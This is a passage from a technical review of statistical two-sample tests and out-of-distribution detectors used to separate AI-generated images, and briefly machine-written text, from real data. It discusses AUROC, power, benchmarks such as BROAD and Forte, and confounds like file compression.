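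The accuracy also varies between training runs. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) splits the variance of the measured accuracy into two parts. One comes from the finite test set and is at most 1/(4n). The other comes from the choice of training data, the random starting weights and the optimisation, and a larger test set does not reduce it. The paper therefore reports the mean and standard deviation over repeated training runs, since a single failed run may only mean that the network trained badly.

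### What Lopez-Paz and Oquab found

Their main classifier was tiny by current standards, with one hidden layer of 20 units. They first drew both sets from the same normal distribution and confirmed that the test kept to its 5% false-positive rate. They then compared the test with established two-sample tests on several problems.

One problem was to separate a normal distribution from a Student's t-distribution, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The t-distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test did worst of all the tests. Both distributions are symmetric around 0, so samples from one don't tend to rank higher than samples from the other, and the AUROC is 0.5.

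The two distributions are still quite different. With three degrees of freedom, one of the tested settings, the best possible classifier would be right about 59% of the time. It would label a value as Student's t if it was within about 0.63 of zero or more than about 2.8 away, and as normal otherwise. The Kuiper test, which compares the two cumulative distributions over their whole range, did best, and the neural-network C2ST was close behind.

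The C2ST also did well on high-dimensional data. It distinguished machine-learning conference articles on different topics, such as Bayesian inference and neuroscience, with 100% power in all five comparisons, using 138 to 394 test samples and a stricter significance level of 1%. On photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, its power was 99.7%, and two of the six rival tests reached 100%.

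The experiment most relevant to generated images used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to separate the generator's output from real data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that the discriminator is itself a kind of C2ST. Because it may have overfitted to artefacts of its own generator, they trained a fresh classifier on images that neither network had used.

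They trained many GANs on photographs of bedrooms and of faces, for between 1 and 200 passes through the data, and compared 10,000 held-out examples for each. On raw pixels, every test separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however good or bad the pictures looked, because the generated images contained faint checkerboard patterns.

When the classifier is nearly perfect for every generator, its accuracy can't be used to rank them. Lopez-Paz and Oquab therefore passed all the images through a ResNet trained on ImageNet and ran the tests on its features, which gave results that varied enough to rank the generators. They admit that such a ranking is hard to check objectively. The tests on pixels had already shown that the sources differed, so a lower accuracy on the features means only that less of the difference remained in the features, or that the difference was harder for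 the classifier to use.

They also suggest testing generated images against both the generator's training images and new real ones. If the generator has copied its training images, its output may look more like those than like the new ones.

### One sample and many samples

A classifier that is right 52% of the time is almost useless for judging a single image, but testing it on 10,000 images will nearly always show that the sources differ. Small differences add up over many samples, while random variation partly cancels out.

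Suppose that a score is normally distributed with variance 1, and that its mean is 0 for generated images and 0.1 for real ones. The difference between a random real score and a random generated one has mean 0.1 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(0.1/√2), or about 0.53. The best threshold is halfway between the means, at 0.05, and classifies 52% of the images correctly.

Averaging the scores over batches of 1,000 images, each batch from only one source, leaves the difference between the sources' means at 0.1 but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√1,000, or 0.032. The AUROC for telling a real batch from a generated one is then Φ(0.1 × √(1,000/2)), or about 0.99.

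| Images per batch | Standard deviation of the average | AUROC | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.59 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.99 | 94% |

The images must be independent, and each batch must come from a single source. If a tenth of the images in a suspect batch are generated, its average differs from that of a real batch by 0.01, and the AUROC for batches of 1,000 falls to 0.59. Similarly, in the tests in *Failing Loudly* on images of digits and everyday objects, the best method with 100 test images detected 64% of shifts when the change affected every image, but 25% when it affected one in ten.

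Kim and colleagues theoretically analyse two normal distributions that move closer together as the data grow, at a rate that pushes even the best classifier's accuracy towards 50%. A test based on a classifier's accuracy can still have power above the 5% expected by chance. Testing also needs fewer samples than classification when the number of dimensions, d, is large. If the separation between the distributions is fixed, the best test becomes reliable as long as the sample size grows faster than √d, whereas learning a good classifier usually takes a number of samples proportional to d.

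With large samples, a test can also detect differences that hardly matter. *Failing Loudly* compared the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that was supposed to have been divided at random, and found that they differed. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while those in the test set were more open and better centred, and a test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference did not reduce a digit classifier's accuracy. A p-value measures the evidence for a difference, so the held-out accuracy or the AUROC is a better guide to its size.

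### When other statistics have more power

Accuracy is easy to interpret, but a test based on it wastes information because it ignores how far each score is from the threshold and cannot reuse the images used to train the classifier.

Thresholding the scores and setting aside images for training both reduce power, as the two normal distributions with means 0 and 0.1 show. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images and trains on half of them. Even if the classifier learns the ideal threshold, its true accuracy is 52%, so testing its accuracy on the other 1,000 images has a power of 35%. A one-sided Mann-Whitney test on the scores of the same 1,000 images has a power of about 46%. If the researcher had known the right score in advance, she could have skipped training and run the Mann-Whitney test on all 2,000 images, with a power of about 70%.

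Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, studied how much power is lost by using a classifier's accuracy to test whether two sources differ. They considered two normal distributions with different means and the same known covariance. Their classifier was Fisher's linear discriminant, which assigns a sample to the group with the nearer average, measured in units of the usual variation. The power of the accuracy test was worse than that of the best possible test only by a constant factor, even though labelling every sample is a harder problem than deciding whether the sources differ. The power of both tests depended in the same way on the sample size, the number of dimensions and the distance between the means.

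In the published version of this work, Kim and colleagues show that the classifier test needs at least √π (about 1.77) times as many samples to match Hotelling's test, which compares the two average vectors directly. When both groups are the same size, an even split between training and testing gives the most power. They also prove a weaker result for any classifier, that the test's power approaches 100% as the sample grows if the classifier's true accuracy stays above 50% by some fixed margin.

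Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2017), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, are much more critical of accuracy. They calculated that a test based on accuracy needs at least 6.3 times as many samples as Hotelling's test, but they used the 2016 power formula, which has a different constant from the published one. In their simulations, which do not depend on the formula, tests that compare averages usually had more power than tests that use accuracy, with 40 samples in 23 dimensions.

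Part of the reason is that accuracy takes few values in a small sample. With 40 test samples, the probability of 26 or more correct answers is 4.0% under the null hypothesis, and the probability of 25 or more is 7.7%. A test at the 5% level must therefore require at least 26 correct answers, which makes its false positive rate only 4.0%. Rosenblatt and colleagues tried breaking ties at random, but this recovered little of the lost power.

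They also reanalysed brain scans of about 200 people, who each heard 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. For each small region of the brain, they tested whether activity differed between the two kinds of sound. A test that compared averages found a difference in 1,232 regions. An accuracy test found one in 441 regions, 399 of which the first test had also found. Both tests used the same permutation scheme and the same control of false positives, so the gap is good evidence that the test of averages was more powerful.

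From this they conclude that some other test always has more power than accuracy. But most of their simulations shifted the mean of one group, which their preferred tests are designed to detect. Comparing means would not help separate the normal distribution from the Student's t. They reply that one can transform the data before comparing averages, and for these two distributions the average distance from zero would work. But for photographs, nobody knows in advance which transformation to use.

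Kim and colleagues recommend that a researcher who can say what difference she expects use a powerful test for it, if one exists, especially when data are scarce. If she can't specify the difference and the data are plentiful and highly structured, like images, they recommend a flexible classifier.

*Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2025) keeps the trained classifier but uses the ranking of its scores instead of its accuracy. Its toy example has two normal distributions whose means differ by 0.5. If the means are 0 and 0.5, the ideal threshold is 0.25, which gives 60% accuracy. A badly trained classifier might put the threshold at 2.25, where the accuracy is 51.4%, too low to be significant with 1,000 test samples. The order of the scores has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.64, which is easy to distinguish from chance.

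Their method ranks the score of each generated sample among the scores of real samples. If the sources are the same, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of low ranks is evidence of a difference. The simpler version averages the ranks, which is equivalent to testing whether the classifier's AUROC is above 0.5. The other version draws new real samples for every generated one. It has an exact guarantee against false positives in finite samples, but may need 50 times as many real samples.

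Bansal and colleagues tested both versions on galaxy images reconstructed by a deliberately biased model. They weakened the classifier by mixing its trained weights with random ones. When the mixture was 80% random, the ordinary C2ST detected the bias in 40% of trials, the averaged ranks in 74%, and the version with new real samples in 86%. When it was 95% random, no method detected the bias in more than 16% of trials. Ranking can make up for a bad threshold, but it can't help if the scores contain almost no information about the difference.

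### A fixed score or a trained classifier

A post-hoc detector such as the maximum logit score can also be used in a two-sample test. The researcher computes the score for every real and generated image and compares the two sets of scores. If she compares them using AUROC, she is in effect running a Mann-Whitney test on a single score per image, which she chose in advance.

The score requires no training on generated images, so every image can go into the test and there is no risk of overfitting to them. The same score can be used for every generator and even on a single image, although its power on one image may be very low. If the difference between the sources affects the score, the test may need far fewer samples than a C2ST.

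*Failing Loudly* shows how large this advantage can be. It compared a classifier trained to recognise digits or objects with a network trained to separate the original images from altered ones. The alterations included noise, rotation, adversarial changes and the removal of images from one class. For the first method, it tested each of the ten class probabilities separately, with a stricter significance threshold to correct for running ten tests. It also tried using only the predicted labels. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected.

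| Test images | Ten class probabilities | Predicted labels only | Classifier trained on the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 22% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 57% | 67% |

The fixed probabilities did best at every sample size, and the trained classifier, which had to use half of the data for training, did worst at the smallest sizes. But ten probabilities contain more information than one score, and many of these alterations also make the object harder to recognise. When the only change was slight noise, the fixed probabilities detected it in only 10% of tests, even with 10,000 images. *Failing Loudly* acknowledges that it is easy to construct a shift that leaves a classifier's outputs unchanged, but conjectures that such a shift would be very rare unless someone designed it. This is less reassuring for generated images, because a generator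 learns to produce convincing members of the known classes.

More data can't make up for information that a fixed score lacks. In the invented classifier, the generated dog differs from the real one only in a feature that no class weight uses. A test on the maximum logit would fail to separate a million such dogs from a million real ones, but a classifier trained on the features could separate them after a few examples. The networks that Khan and colleagues retrained on real and generated images show the same advantage in practice.

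AUROC may miss a difference between the two sets of scores, as the Student's t example shows. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, could still detect it. Adding this test takes almost no extra work, but it can find only differences that are present in the score.

A trained classifier can find differences that nobody thought to look for, but it needs enough examples from both sources, and what it learns about one generator may not apply to another. It may also detect differences that are irrelevant to the researcher's question. If the real photographs are JPEG files and the generated ones are not, it may learn to detect the compression. The test would then correctly show that the two sets of files differ, but the researcher would learn nothing about how realistic the pictures are. To prevent this, she has to crop, resize and compress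 both sets in the same way before training the classifier.

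## Detectors tried on generated samples

The most direct test of post-hoc detectors on generated images is BROAD, a benchmark that Guille-Escuret and colleagues built around ImageNet. For its synthetic category, they generated 25 images of each ImageNet class with BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet, and another 25 with Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model. They ran 17 existing detectors on two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), and measured how well each detector's score separated the generated images from real ImageNet photographs.

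Across the two generators, MLS had an average AUROC of 66.1% with the ViT and 57.7% with the ResNet. On photographs of new classes, it scored 95.3% and 73.7%. The other detectors' scores on generated images with the ViT ranged from 38.3% for the length of the logit vector to 77.8% for DICE, which removes the less influential weights from the final layer before computing the energy score. ViM scored 61.0%. A detector's results on new classes were a poor guide to its results on generated images. DICE, for example, was among the weakest detectors of new classes with the ViT, at 55.7%.

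The averages combine very different results for the two generators.

| Detector | ViT, BigGAN | ViT, Stable Diffusion 2 | ResNet, BigGAN | ResNet, Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 54.87% | 77.28% | 42.14% | 73.15% |
| MSP | 54.81% | 74.74% | 41.37% | 69.81% |
| ViM | 46.87% | 75.15% | 32.46% | 74.06% |
| DICE | 86.29% | 69.39% | 51.23% | 67.63% |
| Mahalanobis, averaged over all layers | 54.09% | 90.81% | 40.65% | 81.12% |
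| Length of the logit vector | 42.61% | 33.89% | 59.73% | 59.21% |

ViM's average of 53.26% on the ResNet looks like chance only because it combines opposite results. ViM tended to give BigGAN pictures higher scores than real photographs, and Stable Diffusion pictures lower ones. Glow's average over flat colours and noise looks like chance for the same reason.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that many detectors do significantly better than chance at finding synthetic images, whichever generator made them. Their results support this for Stable Diffusion 2, but on the ResNet, 12 of the 17 detectors had an AUROC below 50% for BigGAN images.

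### Scores that follow the classifier's accuracy

The MLS results are easier to interpret alongside the classifier's accuracy. BROAD also contains real photographs with strong artificial corruptions, so it allows a comparison over a wide range of accuracies.

| Images | ResNet accuracy | ResNet, AUROC of MLS | ViT accuracy | ViT, AUROC of MLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 88.61% | 42.14% | 86.28% | 54.87% |
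| Real ImageNet photographs | 74.2% | 50% by definition | 85.3% | 50% by definition |
| Brightened photographs | 55.64% | 75.53% | 76.12% | 66.00% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.38% | 73.15% | 55.77% | 77.28% |
| Photographs with added snow | 15.58% | 93.76% | 56.82% | 83.20% |
| Blurred photographs | 15.04% | 96.54% | 42.09% | 94.24% |
| Photographs with added noise | 5.68% | 97.65% | 42.85% | 90.97% |

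On both networks, MLS generally separated a set of images from real photographs better when the network classified fewer of those images correctly. The ResNet classified BigGAN's pictures more accurately than real photographs, probably because BigGAN tends to produce typical members of each class, and also gave them higher maximum logits. Judging by this pattern, MLS responds mostly to how easily the network can classify an image, and generated pictures may be easier or harder to classify than real ones.

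Some of the separation for Stable Diffusion 2 may come from pictures that show the wrong object, rather than from the pictures being synthetic. Guille-Escuret and colleagues put a class's name in the prompt, choosing one at random if the class had several. Some names are ambiguous. ImageNet has both a bird and a machine called "crane", so a prompt with that word can produce the wrong object. A photograph of the wrong object would also get a low score.

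Adversarial images, which an attacker alters to make a network fail, do not always follow this pattern. One kind of attack reduced the AUROC of MLS to 18.54% when it targeted the ResNet itself, because it can raise the logit of a wrong class above the usual level.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues also combined detectors by computing eight scores for each real photograph and fitting a mixture of bell curves to the scores jointly. An image can then look unusual because of its combination of scores, even if each score is ordinary by itself. On the ViT, this raised the AUROC for synthetic images to 78.45%, slightly above DICE's. Their version for the ResNet reached 62.38%, below the best single detector.

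Both generators are old, since BigGAN dates from 2018 and Stable Diffusion 2 from 2022. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three newer detectors that, like MLS, need no generated images, though none of them uses a classifier's logits. RIGID compares an image's features with those of a slightly noisy copy, CLIDE fits a probability model to real images, and AEROBLADE compresses and reconstructs an image and measures the error. RIGID's average AUROC fell from 65.9% on seven standard benchmarks to 49.6% on eight sets with recently released generators. CLIDE's fell from 62.7% to 55.8%, and AEROBLADE's from 77.2% to 66.1%.

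### Real photographs from another source

To test whether detectors notice photographs that show two known objects, Guille-Escuret and colleagues selected 2,000 such photographs for BROAD from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. COCO photographs differ from ImageNet's in other ways, including angle, distance and brightness. As a control, to check whether those differences affected the scores, they selected 2,000 more COCO photographs that each showed only one of 17 ImageNet classes, and compared them with ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

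MLS had AUROCs of 71.6% on the ViT and 62.8% on the ResNet for photographs with two known objects, but only 56.2% and 53.3% for the control set. The other detectors, excluding combined ones, ranged from about 47% to 61% on the control set. Guille-Escuret and colleagues describe the control-set results as close to random and conclude that the detectors responded to the presence of several objects, not the change of source.

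The effect was small but not zero. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50 photographs per class, or 850 for the 17 classes. If the team used all of them, the standard deviation from chance would be about 1.2 points, so MLS on the ViT was about five standard deviations above 50%.

Part of that remainder may come from a labelling error. The team matched COCO's classes to ImageNet's by name, which paired COCO's toy kites with ImageNet's kite, a bird of prey. Up to 8% of the control photographs may therefore show an object the classifiers had never learned. If all of these scored below every real ImageNet photograph and the detector did no better than chance on the rest, the AUROC would be 54%.

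Some detectors for street scenes also respond much more to an object's class than to whether it is real or generated. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, studied 40 networks that label every pixel of a street scene and were trained only on Cityscapes, a set of photographs of city streets. They used Stable Diffusion to paint new objects into Cityscapes photographs, including giraffes, bathtubs and arcade machines, which are not Cityscapes classes.

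As a control, Loiseau and colleagues painted in synthetic cars, since the networks had learned cars. The networks' responses to these were close to those for real cars and far from those for the synthetic unknown objects. The paper shows this comparison in a graph, without an AUROC, so it cannot rule out a small difference between real and synthetic cars.

This similarity helped them because they wanted to test detectors on synthetic objects, which works only if a network responds to a generated giraffe much as it does to a real one. For someone who wants to detect generated images, the same similarity would be a failure. Across the 40 networks, average uncertainty on real unknown objects had a correlation of 0.94 with average uncertainty on synthetic ones. The correlations between MLS's detection performance on real and synthetic objects were around 0.8 when they used only the 656 most realistic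 pictures.

### Forte and the neighbours of an image

Detectors that separate generated images from real ones well usually use features that contain more than a classifier's evidence for its classes. *FORTE* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) takes features from CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT-MSN, the last two of which were trained on images without labels. It compares each test image with a set of real reference photographs and with the other test images.

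Every image has a radius, which is the distance from its features to those of its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. Forte then computes four numbers for each test image x:

- Precision is 1 if x lies within the radius of at least one reference photograph, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference photographs whose radius reaches x, divided by k. Ganguly and colleagues also divide by the number of reference photographs, which changes only the scale.
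- Recall is the share of reference photographs that lie within x's own radius.
- Coverage is 1 if the nearest reference photograph is closer to x than x's own radius, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the features are single numbers, k is 1, and the reference photographs are at 0, 1, 2 and 4, so their radii are 1, 1, 1 and 2. The table gives the four numbers for a test image at 1.5 in two test sets.

| Test set | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
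|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.5 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The image is the same and lies in a region that real photographs also occupy, so precision and density don't change. But in the crowded test set, its nearest neighbour is 0.1 away, while the nearest reference photograph is 0.5 away. Recall and coverage fall to zero because the test images resemble one another more than they resemble any real photograph. A generator that makes plausible but repetitive pictures could produce this pattern.

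Ganguly and colleagues divided their real photographs into thirds. They computed the four numbers for one third, with another as the reference, and fitted a model to the results to learn which values are normal for real photographs. They kept the last third for the final test. As a baseline, they fitted the same kinds of model directly to the CLIP features. Their test pictures included golden retrievers made with Stable Diffusion 2 in several ways. For some, the program added noise to a real photograph and then regenerated it. A noise strength of 0.3 leaves the result close to the original, while a strength of 1.0 leaves little of it. Others started from a caption or the name of the class.

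| How the pictures were made | CLIP baseline, AUROC | Forte, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| From a photograph, strength 0.3 | 61.19% | 68.28% |
| From a photograph, strength 0.5 | 59.49% | 82.93% |
| From a photograph, strength 0.7 | 61.23% | 94.19% |
| From a photograph, strength 1.0 | 60.15% | 98.11% |
| From a caption | 80.71% | 96.77% |
| From the class name | 75.73% | 98.26% |

Forte beats the baseline by a large margin, but the recall and coverage it computes for an image depend on the other images in the test set, which is why Ganguly and colleagues call it a two-sample test. A website checking a single suspicious image would have only part of the information that Forte used in these experiments.

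They also ran standard statistical tests on the real and generated features, including the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Mann-Whitney tests and a test that compares averages. The p-values were inconsistent across image generation methods, and the differences in averages were close to zero. They conclude that tests of whole distributions often miss subtle differences between real and generated images.

This conclusion is too broad. The paper's tests compare single numbers, whereas each image has hundreds of features, so the outcome depends on how one reduces the features to a number. Forte's own score is a single number, and at an AUROC of 98% a Mann-Whitney test on it would detect the difference with a handful of images. The Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets of features, also worked in the paper's experiments, rising steadily from 454 at a strength of 0.3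 to 891 at a strength of 1.0.

### Features from newer vision models

Other methods score each image without a batch. ConV (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions*) alters an image slightly, for example by blurring it or shifting its colours, and measures how much its DINOv2 features change. DINOv2 learned to give altered copies of the same photograph similar features, and the features usually change more for generated images. ConV averages the change over 20 random alterations.

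The average AUROC was 87.13% over nine older generators and 87.74% on frames from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The result depended heavily on the network, and the smallest version of DINOv2 reached only 62.84% on the nine generators. Images from more advanced generators were closer to real ones in DINOv2's features.

Brokman, Giloni and colleagues (2025), in *Manifold Induced Biases for Zero-shot and Few-shot Detection of Generated Images*, used a diffusion model instead. Such a model creates an image by gradually removing noise, and at any point it can estimate the direction in which the probability density rises fastest. Brokman and colleagues expected generated images to lie near peaks of the density that the model has learned. They therefore add noise to an image in many random directions and check whether the model's estimates point back towards it. If g is the gradient of the log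 density at a noisy copy and u is the direction of the added noise, their criterion is

−average of (g / ‖g‖) · (u + g) = κ − D.

The curvature κ is high if the density falls away on all sides, and D is the average steepness, so a high κ − D indicates a peak. This score depends on the shape of the density around the image, not its height, which avoids the problem with using likelihood. On about 200,000 images from 20 generators, the method did better than RIGID and AEROBLADE.

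Xu and colleagues found an even simpler way to separate the images. Models like CLIP represent both images and texts as vectors. The method subtracts the vector for the text "a real image" from the vector for "an AI-generated image" and scores each image by its position along the resulting direction. Images that look more generated score higher.

With CLIP, the gap between the average generated image and the average real image was 0.3 standard deviations of the real images, and the average AUROC over 24 test sets was 55.7%. With two newer models, PE-Core and MoE-ViE, the gaps were 2.1 and 2.4 and the AUROCs were 95.7% and 93.5%. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.3 would give an AUROC of about 58% and a gap of 2.1 would give about 93%, close to the measured values.

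The images were the same in each case, so the near-chance result with CLIP came from CLIP's features and how the detector used them. Xu and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have been trained on more AI-generated images. Their detector needs no training, but the models it relies on may well have learned from web captions what generated images look like.

Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, trained a detector on only one generator. They fitted a linear classifier to features from several networks, using about 162,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and as many ImageNet photographs. The largest version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, performed best, with an average AUROC of 98.8% over ten generators, nine of which were not used in training. Two of the ten appeared in November 2025 and January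 2026, too late for their images to have been in DINOv3's training data. Adjusting the network as well with LoRA, which trains small additions to its weights, raised the average to 99.5%.

But the average depends on which images are tested. Xu and colleagues tested another team's detector of nearly the same design, a linear classifier on DINOv3 features. It averaged 97.6% on standard benchmarks, but 87.2% on the sets with images from the latest generators and 61.5% on the hardest of those sets.

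Cozzolino and colleagues then tested what their detector responds to. They ran a diffusion model in reverse to turn a photograph partly into noise, then let the model regenerate it. When they stopped adding noise early, the copy looked almost identical to the photograph. The detector's score still moved towards "synthetic", often well before the copy became visibly different. The detector was therefore not relying on mistakes such as extra fingers or impossible shadows.

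They also made hybrids of each photograph and its copy, combining the low frequencies of one (broad, gradual changes in brightness and colour) with the high frequencies of the other (fine detail). The detector still tended to classify a hybrid as synthetic when its low frequencies came from the copy, while the opposite combination moved the score towards real. Earlier work on generated images had concentrated on fine detail, which resizing and compression easily remove. Low-frequency traces survive better, and this detector's accuracy hardly changed when the team resized the images or compressed them heavily.

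The copies also varied mainly along fewer directions than the originals. Cozzolino and colleagues measured this with the effective dimensionality, exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ), where pⱼ is the share of the variation along direction j. With two directions, it is 2 if their shares are equal but only about 1.4 if one has 90%. The effective dimensionality fell as the model regenerated more of the image. The hybrid test left out copies that the detector had not labelled synthetic. The analysis covers only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, so the same traces may not explain the detector's success with other generators.

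### Machine text as the familiar class

If generated samples vary less than real ones, they may be easier to model. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) models machine-written text as in-distribution and treats human-written text as OOD.

One of their methods, DeepSVDD, uses a language network called RoBERTa to turn each text into a vector. It computes a centre c from the machine-written training texts and trains the network to reduce their average squared distance from it,

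(1/N) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖²,

where φ(xᵢ) is the vector for text i. A new text far from the centre counts as human. On DeepFake, a collection of texts from 27 language models and from human writers, the AUROC was 98.3% and FPR95 was 8.9%. It was 97.9% for topics and kinds of text absent from training, and 93.4% for language models absent from training.

Zeng and colleagues train the network for this task, so these are not post-hoc detectors. They train on human as well as machine-written text, with a loss that includes a term for pulling similar labelled examples together and pushing different ones apart. The results therefore don't show that an existing model's scores would separate the two kinds of text. The paper's table and discussion also give conflicting figures for several rival methods, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

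They reverse the usual roles because they consider human writing too varied for any training set to represent. With their encoder, the average distance between two texts in DeepFake was 0.30 if both were machine-written and 0.47 if both were human-written. They also prove that a two-class detector can have nearly the lowest possible loss on its training distribution and still do badly on a broader range of human writing. If half of the texts are human and the chi-squared divergence between the training writers and all writers is 99, the excess loss on the broader range can be more than 45 times the limit on the excess loss in training. The theorem shows that such a detector exists, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

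### Compression, size and the choice of real images

High AUROCs can also come from irrelevant differences such as compression, since most real photographs in these collections are JPEGs and most generated pictures are PNGs, which don't lose detail.

Xu and colleagues tested for this with 150 real and 150 generated images from each of their 24 test sets. They prepared four versions of each image: unprocessed, JPEG, WebP, and one that imitated three rounds of reposting on social media. They then tried all 16 combinations of a version for the real images and a version for the generated ones. These include six pairs of combinations in which the real and generated images swap versions, which should make little difference to a detector that responds only to whether an image was generated.

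For eight of the ten trained detectors, the exchange changed the AUROC by between 5.7 and 35.7 points on average. NPR, which relies on relations between neighbouring pixels, changed the most. Its AUROC in the worst combination was 13.2%, so it usually scored real images as more synthetic than generated ones. Methods that learn nothing from generated images can have the same problem. AEROBLADE's AUROC changed by 14.6 points on average and was 48.9% in its worst combination.

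The direction from "a real image" to "an AI-generated image" was also sensitive to irrelevant differences. When Xu and colleagues saved the same photographs in different sizes and formats, the score typically changed by 0.91 standard deviations, more than a third of the gap between real and generated images in the same model. Real paintings, illustrations, 3D renders, screenshots and documents scored 0.8 to 3.6 standard deviations above real photographs. The 3D renders, which the researchers counted as real, scored nearly as high as generated images.

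Their full detector, SaySee, corrects these errors in two ways. First, it compares descriptions of the same kind of picture, such as "an AI-generated painting of an animal" and "a painting of an animal made by a human artist", so that being a painting no longer counts as evidence. Second, it subtracts the effect of each file format, which Xu and colleagues measured on real photographs. They did not use text for this because text descriptions of JPEG quality separated compressed images from uncompressed ones with AUROCs of only 40% to 51%, even though the image vectors contained clear evidence of compression. SaySee averaged 98.2% over the 24 test sets and 94.6% in the worst combination of formats, up from 88.5% with the original two sentences. The format correction is incomplete, because compression affects the scores of generated images less than those of real ones.

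Researchers often make each generated image used to train a detector by passing a real photograph through a generative model, so that the two match in content and size. Xu and colleagues point out that this reconstruction leaves its own traces, which the detector may learn instead.

The source of the real images matters as much as their format. Cozzolino and colleagues trained with ImageNet photographs but took their real test images from RAISE, a separate collection of unprocessed camera photographs, so the detector could not succeed just by recognising ImageNet. In the Sora experiment, the real images were web pictures from LAION and the generated ones were video frames, so some of ConV's AUROC of 87.74% may reflect that difference.

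Sensitive features can also separate two sets of real images. Ganguly and colleagues used Forte to compare MRI scans from two public medical collections and got AUROCs between 95.98% and 100%, depending on the scans and the model they fitted. They attribute this to differences in how each study acquired its scans. They also compared ImageNet with ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected by imitating ImageNet's original procedure, and Forte's AUROC was 59.28%. An AUROC of 59% on generated images would therefore be no higher than Forte's AUROC on these new real photographs.

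## What a chance-level result does and does not show

Suppose a researcher scores 200 real and 200 generated pictures of dogs with the maximum logit, gets an AUROC of 0.51, and concludes that nobody can tell the two sources apart. She is assuming that 400 images are enough to estimate the AUROC precisely, that an AUROC of 0.5 means the two sources have the same score distribution, and that the score preserves any difference between the images. She is also assuming that other detectors would fail and that nobody used the score to choose the generated images. Any of these assumptions can be false when the measured AUROC is close to 0.5.

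### Too few images

With 200 images from each source, an AUROC of 0.51 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.57. If the true AUROC is 0.55, a two-sided test at the 5% level will detect a difference from chance in only about 41% of experiments of this size.

Her null result should therefore change her mind very little. The test gives a null result 95% of the time if the true AUROC is 0.5 and 59% of the time if it is 0.55, so the result is only 1.6 times as likely under 0.5. If she thought the two values equally likely beforehand, she should now give 0.5 a probability of 62%. With 1,000 images from each source, the test would miss an AUROC of 0.55 only about 3% of the time, and a null result would raise the probability of 0.5 to 97%.

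### Different scores with the same AUROC

More images don't help if the scores differ in a way that doesn't affect the AUROC. Suppose the scores of real images are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of generated images are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. As in the Student's t example, both distributions are symmetric around 0, so the AUROC is 0.5.

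The two distributions still differ considerably. Real scores are denser than generated ones between −1.36 and 1.36, and generated scores are denser everywhere else. That interval contains 82.6% of the real scores and 50.3% of the generated ones. The difference, 0.32, is the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that a perfect detector could always separate. Ranking images by how close their scores are to zero gives an AUROC of (2/π) × arctan 2, or about 0.70.

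| Measure, applied to the same scores | Result | Value if the scores were equally distributed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUROC of closeness to zero | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| FPR95 | 79% | 95% |
| Largest gap between cumulative distributions | 0.16 | 0 |
| TV | 0.32 | 0 |

A generator could produce this pattern if some of its images are unusually typical of their class and others are botched. Pooling several generators can have a similar effect, because the AUROC for a mixture is the average of its parts' AUROCs, weighted by their shares. ViM's near-chance average in BROAD arose this way. Plotting the two sets of scores would reveal most such cases, but any new ranking rule devised after seeing the plot needs to be tested on fresh images.

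### Scores that lose the difference

Very different images can produce identical score distributions. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it was about 95% accurate on those three classes. When they used its features to detect pictures of dogs, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 0.537. Dogs are clearly distinguishable from the training classes, but the network had not learned the features that separate dogs from cats.

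Li and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between ImageNet and OOD images remains in the features of ordinary networks. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet and each of several OOD sets, they trained a linear classifier on features from both. They call this classifier an oracle because a normal detector never sees OOD examples. On the harder sets, even the oracle made mistakes on new images, and Li and colleagues consider these errors unavoidable for any feature-based detector. That claim is a little too strong, since a more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

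Li and colleagues tested an oracle version of the Mahalanobis detector, restricted to the feature directions that best separated a particular OOD set. Its AUROC was more than ten points higher on average than the ordinary detector's. The directions that helped with one OOD set made detection worse on others. So the features often contained the information needed to detect the OOD images, but finding the right directions required examples of those images.

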